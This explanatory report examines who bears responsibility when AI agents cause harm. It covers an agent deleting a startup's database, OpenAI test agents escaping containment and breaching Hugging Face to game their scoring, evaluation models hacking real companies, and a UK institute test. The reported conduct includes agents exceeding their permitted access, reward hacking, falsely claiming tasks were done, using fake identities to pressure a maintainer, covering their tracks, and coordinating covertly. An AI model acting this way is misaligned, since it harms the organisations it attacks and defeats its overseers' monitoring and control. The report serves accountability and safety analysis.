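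Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, so their employer benefits from these worries. They also surveyed 370 executives, and 80.2 percent rated automatically blocking agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical. The survey shows demand for controls but doesn't measure how often agents misuse the access they inherit.

### Whose instructions does an agent follow?

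*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of six agents that had to deal with several people at once. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case.

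The study defines three roles. The owner sets up an agent and controls its permissions, the provider supplies the model, and a non-owner is anyone else who talks to the agent. In the terms used for PocketOS, the owner is the deployer and the provider is the developer. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, or could be fooled by someone impersonating the owner. One agent was trying to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting an email. It disabled its email program instead, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

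When an AI agent deletes files for a stranger, the stranger gave the order, the agent's owner granted it access, and the model provider trained a model that complied. The developer of the software connecting the model to the chat server may also have failed to include a reliable way to check identities. A court could reasonably find fault with all four.

The study does not measure how often these failures happen, because the researchers were looking for them and needed only one success to demonstrate a weakness. They had also given the agents unrestricted command-line access, which a careful owner might not do. The agents resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge an email. They rarely took the initiative, and usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. The PocketOS agent behaved very differently, which suggests that much depends on the surrounding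 software and settings, and therefore on firms other than the model's developer.

### Records in four places

Anyone investigating the PocketOS deletion would need evidence from all four firms. PocketOS had the project files, including the one that contained the token. Cursor's software handled the instructions, the conversation and the agent's commands. Anthropic's model received text and returned the next step, and Railway's servers received the final request. How much each firm kept, and for how long, would depend on its settings and contracts.

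None of these records would be enough alone. Railway could see a valid token and a deletion request, but Abdelwahab says its API treated the request like one from any customer's script. The agent's conversation could show why it sent the request, but not what else Railway could have recovered. In this case, the main parts of the record became public because Crane and Railway both chose to publish.

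Finding the error takes work even with a complete log, so researchers have tried to automate the search. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. For each log, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time but the right step only 14.2 percent of the time.

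Better methods followed within months. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West et al., 2025) had a model propose a cause, imagine the smallest correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. Courts similarly ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's mistake. The method identified the step at fault in 47.5 percent of the benchmark's automatically generated cases and 29.3 percent of its harder, hand-built ones. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these figures are best read as an early baseline.

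Higher accuracy would still leave most of the legal question unresolved. In the PocketOS case, such a method might correctly identify the moment when the agent decided to use the token. It would have no basis for selecting Railway's missing delay, because Railway made that design decision long before and no agent's log records it. A firm that wanted to blame the agent's deployer could present the result as objective while leaving out its own contribution to the failure.

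### Where the contracts put responsibility

Suppliers' terms usually favour the supplier when something goes wrong. Christoph Treude read 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, in a study summarised by Farrag and Saber (2026) in *Where Accountability Lives*. He found that suppliers typically give users the rights to a tool's output and make them responsible for its correctness and consequences. This is sensible when a programmer reads each suggested line before using it, but harder to justify when an agent carries out a long series of steps and the user sees only the result.

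Farrag and Saber compared such terms with the products they cover. They collected 121 items, including 18 policy documents from seven suppliers, and product documentation for four tools: Cursor, Claude Code, Devin and GitHub Copilot's cloud agent. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion. But its documentation describes a product that can evaluate a code change and record its own approval if the change falls below a risk threshold the customer has set, which leaves the user responsible for a judgement the product made.

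Farrag and Saber also found nothing in the collected documentation that would record whether a user had done the checking the terms require. A log may show that someone clicked "approve" without showing whether that person read the code. This finding deserves some caution because other readers, whom they asked to test eight of their claims that something was missing from the documents, disproved five. They also studied what suppliers publish, so their work cannot show how carefully users check in practice. The terms require users to check, but a rental firm that lost its bookings never agreed to those terms.

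Farrag and Saber connect their findings to what the scholar Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. PocketOS only partly fits this description, because it had little control over the model or Railway's API but did control its backups and the file containing the token.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, offer a theory of why responsibility can stay with one firm while the work moves to others. They distinguish the place where users start and direct a task from what they call the accountability boundary, where someone reviews the result, keeps the evidence and answers for the result. AI agents make it easy to pass work between companies, but responsibility moves with the work only if the result is easy to check and if law, contracts and professional rules allow another firm to take it on.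 A company can therefore hire another firm to extract figures from invoices, since errors are easy to find, but an auditor who signs a company's accounts can't pass that responsibility to a software supplier.

PocketOS's customers had paid it to keep their bookings, and it remained answerable to them whichever supplier's product failed. The case fits Hydari and Muzaffar's theory but doesn't test it, and they support the theory with illustrations from fields such as law, auditing and medicine instead of data. They also predict a problem they call rule debt, which builds up when a company's rules move out of controlled systems and into informal instructions to agents. PocketOS had this problem on a small scale. Its rule against destructive commands was an instruction to the model, while the token in the unrelated file gave the agent permission to run such commands.

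## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach, July and August 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that AI agents had broken into its systems. It could not tell who was running them, whereas Jer Crane had known within minutes which agent had deleted his database. The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI did not know about the break-in. They had left a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test.

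### The victim publishes first

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 and July 13, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company told the public about the attack on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" but said the company did not know which model powered it. The model might have been a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed, or one that anybody could download. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it apologised to users for any disruption. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) appeared on July 20, before OpenAI's role was public.

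OpenAI describes its side of these events in its August technical report. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI therefore learned of its role a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face's public notice.

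OpenAI admitted its role the next day, July 21, but its wording flattered the company. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could suggest that the team had caught the attack on Hugging Face. The August report shows that the alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own network, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. Hugging Face's evidence then helped OpenAI connect that activity to the attack.

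Hugging Face also published the first detailed account, which Fortune reporter Emily Forlini dates to July 27. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the 23-page account with the short update OpenAI posted a day later. OpenAI staff gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, and the company published its technical report on August 26, almost six weeks after Hugging Face's first notice.

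Hugging Face could publish so much so early partly because it had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server the agents had taken over. Without these logs, it would have depended on OpenAI for much of the information about what the agents had done. It analysed the logs with GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, because safeguards on the commercial models it tried first had blocked much of the work. Those safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

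### JFrog, Modal and the unnamed services

The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own servers to store and deliver software packages. JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, had not known about the flaws. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*, JFrog released fixes for all its customers and acknowledged its part a day before OpenAI named the product. JFrog credited OpenAI with finding the flaws.

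JFrog could have put more emphasis on OpenAI's choices as a customer. ToolsLib (2026) reported that, according to JFrog's release notes, the flaws could combine into a critical attack if a customer had turned on a setting called Anonymous Access. OpenAI's timeline mentions anonymous access tokens, which suggests that OpenAI had turned the setting on. JFrog only hints at this kind of criticism in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). In an update on August 5, the company said that customers who host Artifactory themselves need to put more effort into monitoring and updating it, and that agents can exploit "even an upload credential left behind". It also praised OpenAI's openness.

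JFrog also argued that the speed of repairs is now the most important factor in security. That argument suits JFrog, which repaired its product quickly, but OpenAI's chronology shows that blocking one flaw quickly was not enough to contain the agents. OpenAI found that agents had taken over Artifactory on July 5. It blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to JFrog on July 6. By July 8, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

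Press coverage was less favorable to the cloud company Modal. OpenAI's agents had entered an application that one of Modal's customers ran on its service, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) described Modal itself as the second company the agents had hacked. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had let anyone on the internet run code in the application, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On July 29, Hugging Face amended its account of the attack to make clear that nobody had breached Modal's own infrastructure.

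Forlini noted that Hugging Face made this change quietly. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that silently revising an incident report would be a failure, though revising one is not a failure in itself. A dated correction matters most to a firm in Modal's position, because people who read only the first version may still think the firm's platform was unsafe.

The correction shifted the blame from Modal to its customer, whom neither company named. Modal said in its own statement that public access without a login is "never the default" on its service. The customer had to choose the riskier setting, so Modal had a better defence than Snowflake had.

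OpenAI's agents also used other people's accounts. In its July 28 update, OpenAI counted four accounts on four services in connection with the Hugging Face attack. The agents used one as a relay and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. When asked the next day whether there could be more victims, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "There could be, yeah." The August report identifies one of the services only as "Organization 1" and states that the agents used credentials already exposed online. OpenAI promised to notify the services directly, but outsiders cannot ask an unnamed company whether it agrees with OpenAI's description of the damage.

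### Why the firms hardly blamed one another

Every company could blame another for part of the breach. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards and failed to contain them. JFrog's and Hugging Face's software both had flaws. Some Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials, and Modal's customer had left its application open. Yet the public argument was mild compared with Delta's dispute with CrowdStrike. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, supplied a quotation for OpenAI's admission in which he thanked the company for its collaboration.

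Clear attribution partly explains OpenAI's response. Once the two firms had matched the stolen credentials, OpenAI could not plausibly deny that the agents were its own, and Hugging Face had already involved law enforcement. But knowing whose agents they were does not settle how much each firm's mistake contributed. OpenAI could have stressed Hugging Face's flaws, as Amazon had done with Capital One's firewall. It mentioned them often, along with JFrog's flaws and the exposed credentials, but did not use them to excuse itself. In August, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred."

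The firms also depended on one another. OpenAI was a customer of both JFrog and Hugging Face, and JFrog wrote that it expected to keep working with OpenAI's security staff. A supplier has little reason to embarrass a prominent customer that has just found flaws in its product and helped to fix them. This explains JFrog's restraint better than the other firms'. Dependence does not always prevent a lawsuit, since Delta sued CrowdStrike despite relying on its software.

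Firms could gain good publicity by being generous about blame. JFrog presented its quick fixes as a reason to trust it. Hugging Face, which hosts freely downloadable models, could point out that one of them had helped when commercial models refused. Modal had no such benefit to gain, and its statement placed the fault elsewhere most plainly. This pattern fits the idea that publicity influenced the firms' statements, although Modal also had a specific error to correct.

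OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another commercial reason to avoid a public quarrel with Hugging Face. A quarrel would have looked bad to investors, and Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, argued that OpenAI's handling of the breach would probably affect the share price. But the sale also gave OpenAI a reason to reveal as little as possible, and a former employee told Forlini that friends at the company had stopped talking about the incident. OpenAI's quick admission does not show which motive was stronger, since the company could hardly have kept its role secret for long.

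The small size of the known loss may matter as much as any of these. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. The breach did not affect millions of people, as Capital One's did, or cause a business loss like Delta's. A company with little money to recover and few claims to defend against has less reason to blame the other firm publicly. Lawsuits and state investigations came later.

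Accepting fault in public also had few legal consequences for OpenAI at first. In early August, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime statute, and compared the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped its creator's control. He suspected that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. However, liability under computer crime law usually depends on intent, and OpenAI's staff repeatedly said at Black Hat that the company had not intended the agents' behaviour.

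### What Delangue asked for and what he got

Delangue made demands of OpenAI but did not sue. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he asked OpenAI to release complete records of the agents' actions for researchers to study. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's community to use in building cyber defences. He called the event the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent and wrote that it deserved "an unprecedented response!"

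Some security researchers preferred the simpler explanation that OpenAI had set up its test environment improperly. According to The Next Web, what OpenAI owed depends on which explanation is right. If agents can now escape from well-built environments, every AI developer has a new problem and a large fund for defence makes sense, but if OpenAI's engineers made an avoidable mistake, the company owes an apology and repairs.

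Companies usually emphasise an agent's independence to reduce their own blame, as Railway's chief executive did when he spoke of a "rogue customer AI", but Delangue emphasised it to argue for more blame. OpenAI's later report supports parts of both accounts, because the agents found previously unknown flaws and OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop them. A company that runs agents capable of finding such flaws has more reason to watch them closely.

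Delangue did not treat the agents' abilities as an excuse. He told Forlini he was "not really sure" why a leading AI company would not constantly monitor its agents' logs, which he considered a basic precaution.

OpenAI had agreed to neither demand when The Next Web wrote about them in late July. It did admit Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which let Hugging Face's security staff use OpenAI's models to improve their defences. On August 26, OpenAI published short excerpts from the agents' messages and reasoning in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also gave outside investigators about 1,300 full transcripts, but under terms that kept most of the material private. These disclosures met a small part of Delangue's first demand. In the August post, OpenAI did not pledge computing power for Hugging Face's community.

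OpenAI had understandable reasons for both refusals. The full records would show competitors how its unreleased model behaves, and they contain attack methods and other people's data, so a safe release would have required heavy editing. The $100 million Delangue asked for was roughly 7 to 25 times the computing cost of OpenAI's own inquiry, which Forlini estimated at $4 million to $15 million. But without a lawsuit or an order from a regulator, nobody could require OpenAI to explain why it refused.

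### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's August report contains strong evidence against the company. For weeks before the breach, agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages through Artifactory and finding ways onto the internet. OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this three times.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the improvised message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | The security leaders handling the July 5 incident were still unaware of the board |
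| June 27 | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory | Responders took it offline and blocked the known flaw; the tests resumed on July 7 |

The June 27 alert is the most damaging. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders traced the activity to the right test, but they let the test continue. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response on July 5 still did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although two groups of employees had already seen it. OpenAI concedes that these signals could have prompted an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight is a fair excuse for the events in May, when the pattern was new, but a weaker one for resuming the tests two days after finding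 that agents had seized control of a shared system.

The case resembles that of Andrew Harris's warnings inside Microsoft, except that within six weeks OpenAI published an account of the signals it had missed. OpenAI did not say who decided to let the tests continue or explain why the team that saw the message board in May failed to reach the security leaders. It wrote that it was still reviewing the processes involved.

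OpenAI could also have used protections it already had. It did not apply its monitoring of models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct to these tests, or the instructions and controls it uses in its commercial products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding some of those instructions and controls could reduce the agents' tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to leave safeguards off, which was to measure the models' full hacking ability, but the tests then needed better containment and closer supervision. Because OpenAI could add both in one place, it was probably the cheapest cost avoider for most of the harm.

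### Changes made and changes promised

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on July 20 and removed Artifactory from the affected environment. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack. It also paused a major stage of training for models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Pausing work sets a company back against its competitors, so these steps are better evidence than an apology that OpenAI took the breach seriously.

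OpenAI now monitors its models' reasoning in all training and testing where the models can use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. When the system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring by studying this incident. The 30-minute rule addresses the failure of June 27 more directly, because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

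Under "Changes made" headings, OpenAI also listed several tools it was still "developing", including one to stop a dangerous test across the whole company. It was still building a system that would end a test if nobody answered an alert. These measures will count as learning only once they work, which outsiders cannot easily check.

### The outside review and its limits

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

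Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, and they wanted to make those answers look legitimate. Their review corrected the public account from Hugging Face and OpenAI, which had both written that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Hiding the solutions more carefully would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

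The researchers learned as much as they did partly because OpenAI kept answering their requests. They had planned one two-day visit to review about 285 selected transcripts. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied many more transcripts. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

OpenAI limited the researchers' review to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The May warning came before the review period. The warnings of June 27 and July 5 fell within it, but the terms did not allow the researchers to judge how OpenAI's staff had responded. Although the researchers could explain in detail why agents joined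 an attack, they could not explain why people had let the tests continue.

OpenAI also asked them to add a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was worth asking because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. But it also drew attention to the test's designers, who had warned that some tasks might be impossible and had no part in running the test at OpenAI. OpenAI itself chose to give some agents far more time to reason than its products allow, and it found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

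OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review apart from the general scope and terms. Citing its intellectual property, it allowed only thirty raw excerpts of agents' reasoning, though the researchers' private report to the company had included more than a hundred. It also suggested changes of emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings, but disclosed that some of their drafting and editing decisions were influenced by worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Breach investigators face similar pressure when lawyers control their work, but they seldom tell the public about it.

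Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents. Those instructions could help show whether OpenAI had clearly told the agents which systems were off limits. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment on this point. METR and Redwood had agreed to cover the agents' instructions, so the omission did not put them entirely beyond outside review.

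Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems. She noted that OpenAI's report left out the agents' messages the company had shown at Black Hat, although OpenAI printed examples in its accompanying post. Some of the underlying evidence may stay private for legal reasons. OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, and companies use this kind of arrangement to claim legal privilege over breach reports.

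Other companies could still act on what the firms had published. JFrog's customers received the fixes whether or not they ran AI agents, and Hugging Face advised security teams to prepare in advance a model they could run on their own computers. Anthropic searched its records because of the breach and found three unrelated cases in which its models had also broken into other organisations' systems.

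## One evaluation contractor and four AI companies, April to October 2026

All three cases Anthropic found happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that AI developers hire to measure how well their models can hack. The test instructions told the models they had no internet access, but the machines they worked on were online. Irregular also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and the same fault let those models into real organisations' systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had first escaped from a closed environment, which the models in Irregular's tests did not need to do.

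### Three break-ins in six runs

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of data (the "flag") on a target computer and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems.

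Four of the six runs affected the same company. Irregular had invented a target whose name matched a real website's domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, it found the real one online, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but continued. In two of those runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

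In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's programmers to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package and published it under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year shown on the systems was 2026.

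An unreleased research model carried out the sixth. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded the company was real.

Irregular and Anthropic each controlled part of the setup. Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional company's name. In its prompt, Anthropic told the model there was no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic acknowledged that measures on both sides could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking the connections beforehand and reading the transcripts more thoroughly.

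Reading the transcripts would not have taken much work. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had existed for about three months. The victims had less chance of noticing, and neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had detected the intrusion. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who welcomed the review but was concerned that nobody seemed to have monitored the tests in real time.

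### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27, though it was still trying to reach one of the organisations when it published its report on July 30. The report attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and elsewhere to a misconfiguration that neither firm had known about. The two words suggest different faults, since a misconfiguration is a mistake by whoever set up the machines, while a misunderstanding means the firms had different ideas of how the machines should be set up.

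Some evidence suggests a misunderstanding. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. The tests typically had internet access, but it was unclear how each side expected them to run. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that the model in Google's case was not supposed to have internet access. If Irregular had promised Anthropic a sealed environment, most of the fault for the open connection is Irregular's. But Anthropic should have checked before telling its models they had no internet access if such tests usually had it. Anthropic's report quotes no contract or correspondence that would settle the matter. News coverage was less careful to distinguish these possibilities, and Nolan's article simply describes a misconfiguration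 by Irregular.

Near the end of the report, Anthropic wrote that "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In a blameless postmortem, engineering staff study how a failure happened without looking for a culprit, so that people are not afraid to report mistakes. With this wording, Anthropic committed to making repairs without waiting for Irregular, but did not concede any particular share of the fault.

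Anthropic was also less neutral about its competitor. It listed several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of them flattering to Anthropic, such as having found its own cases through a voluntary review. It also judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic had accepted responsibility for the repairs, but it attributed most of the fault to an environment that another firm had built.

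Anthropic described substantial repairs in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31. They included a new program that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had also paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them under a set of practices for evaluators. Under these practices, test environments should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution and monitor the model as it works. Anthropic admitted that a company-wide security effort it had begun in April had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

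### The incident the first review missed

Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the 141,006 runs, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. The company found the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was preparing an independent review. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. This raised the total to seven runs and put the first known break-in about three months earlier than Anthropic had reported in July.

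Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident in a longer assessment that followed the August post. By then it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but the same assessment describes a monitoring program that missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it classified the targets as simulated based on the model's reasoning. A search that relies on one model to judge another's transcripts could make the same mistake.

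The later assessment also describes the Opus 4.7 incident as more serious, stating that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report did not mention any deletion. Anthropic published its first account quickly, which helped others start looking but also left the account incomplete. Hugging Face also had to amend its early report, but preparations for an outside review revealed Anthropic's largest omission.

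### One fault, four announcements

OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's July review, which led to discoveries at other companies. Irregular had not known about the open connection until Anthropic detected it. On July 29, two days after Anthropic notified it, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during a test. Anthropic's review thus helped to uncover a separate break-in by OpenAI's models.

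| Developer | How it learned of its case | When the public learned | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, July 23–24 | July 30 | Anthropic's report |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | OpenAI's report |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular, late July | First week of August | Meta's confirmation to the press |
| Google | Notice from Irregular, late July | September 18 | Google's confirmation after a Wall Street Journal report |

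OpenAI (2026) described a case much like Anthropic's first. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the website there, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI attributed the model's internet access to "a misconfiguration in the testing environment" and repeated Irregular's finding that the damage did not extend beyond the site's own data.

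On August 7, a reporter asked Irregular whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced the problem. Irregular said it was still investigating and declined to give details, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). It called the three known cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether this ruled out further incidents. Irregular later told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so it must have known about Google's case when it declined to answer. A duty of confidentiality may have kept Irregular from naming Google, but Google was free to disclose its own case.

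*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the late confirmation changes how the whole series looks. While the announcements arrived one at a time, readers could not tell whether four companies had independently lost control of their models, which would be evidence about what models can do, or whether one test environment had been badly configured, which is a supplier management problem. But a single open connection explains only how the models got online, not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew to be real or why Mythos 5 went to such lengths to publish malware.

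Irregular played down the models' conduct in its statements. Martin noted that the firm denied any "sophisticated cyber action", although Anthropic had described the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went. In another statement, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular argued that the issues its evaluations uncovered showed the need for rigorous testing. Irregular sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also left out that Anthropic discovered the open connection by reviewing old transcripts, not through the tests themselves.

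Irregular told OpenAI that it had added safeguards to the environment, and told Sabin in September that it had fixed all known issues weeks earlier. It also promised a white paper on running such tests safely. The fixes protect all of Irregular's clients at once, but other evaluators can learn little from them until Irregular explains what went wrong.

### Google's "mistaken identity"

The three break-ins by Google's Gemini model happened in May. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company. In one case, the model guessed passwords until it got into a protected system, and in the other two it used credentials it found in a public repository. Sabin reports that the model stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real.

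Google told the Wall Street Journal that it had not disclosed the incidents because it did not consider them misalignment. It called them a case of "mistaken identity", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately" and that her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing.

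This defence has some merit. The model had reason to treat its target as a practice one and, unlike Opus 4.7, it stopped when it found otherwise. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, agreed that the details "point to human error" and noted that Gemini reportedly took no information. Google also told the victims privately, so they could protect themselves without a public announcement.

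But the absence of misalignment is a poor reason not to tell the public. A company whose password Gemini guessed suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was misaligned, and other developers that hire contractors needed to know how widespread the fault was. Two days before Google's confirmation, OpenAI had published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Such a framework makes an incident's classification more important, because if misalignment is the only trigger for disclosure, a developer that blames the test environment never has to report the break-in. OpenAI did not avoid disclosure this way, as it had reported its own Irregular case separately.

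Anthropic's experiments also weaken the argument from Gemini's decision to stop. In July, Anthropic had presented its research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. It later reran the model from different points in the same transcript, a method it calls resampling, and the model continued the attack most of the time. The original decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome". Gemini stopped in all three cases, which is better evidence than one case, but only similar tests could show how reliably it would stop again.

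### The UK institute's test

A second set of incidents helps to separate the effects of the setup from those of the model, because this time the evaluator deliberately gave its agents internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wanted its agents to have the same resources as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

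In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

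The agents also affected one another. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had left in public view. AISI counted the action against GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agent that exposed the token also contributed, as did AISI itself, which ran the test and let both agents onto the internet.

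The incidents began on July 25, two days after Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations. AISI noticed the activity on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. It shut down the evaluation within about an hour. Anthropic did not publish its reasons for stopping until July 30. Other organisations testing the same model could have used that information a week earlier.

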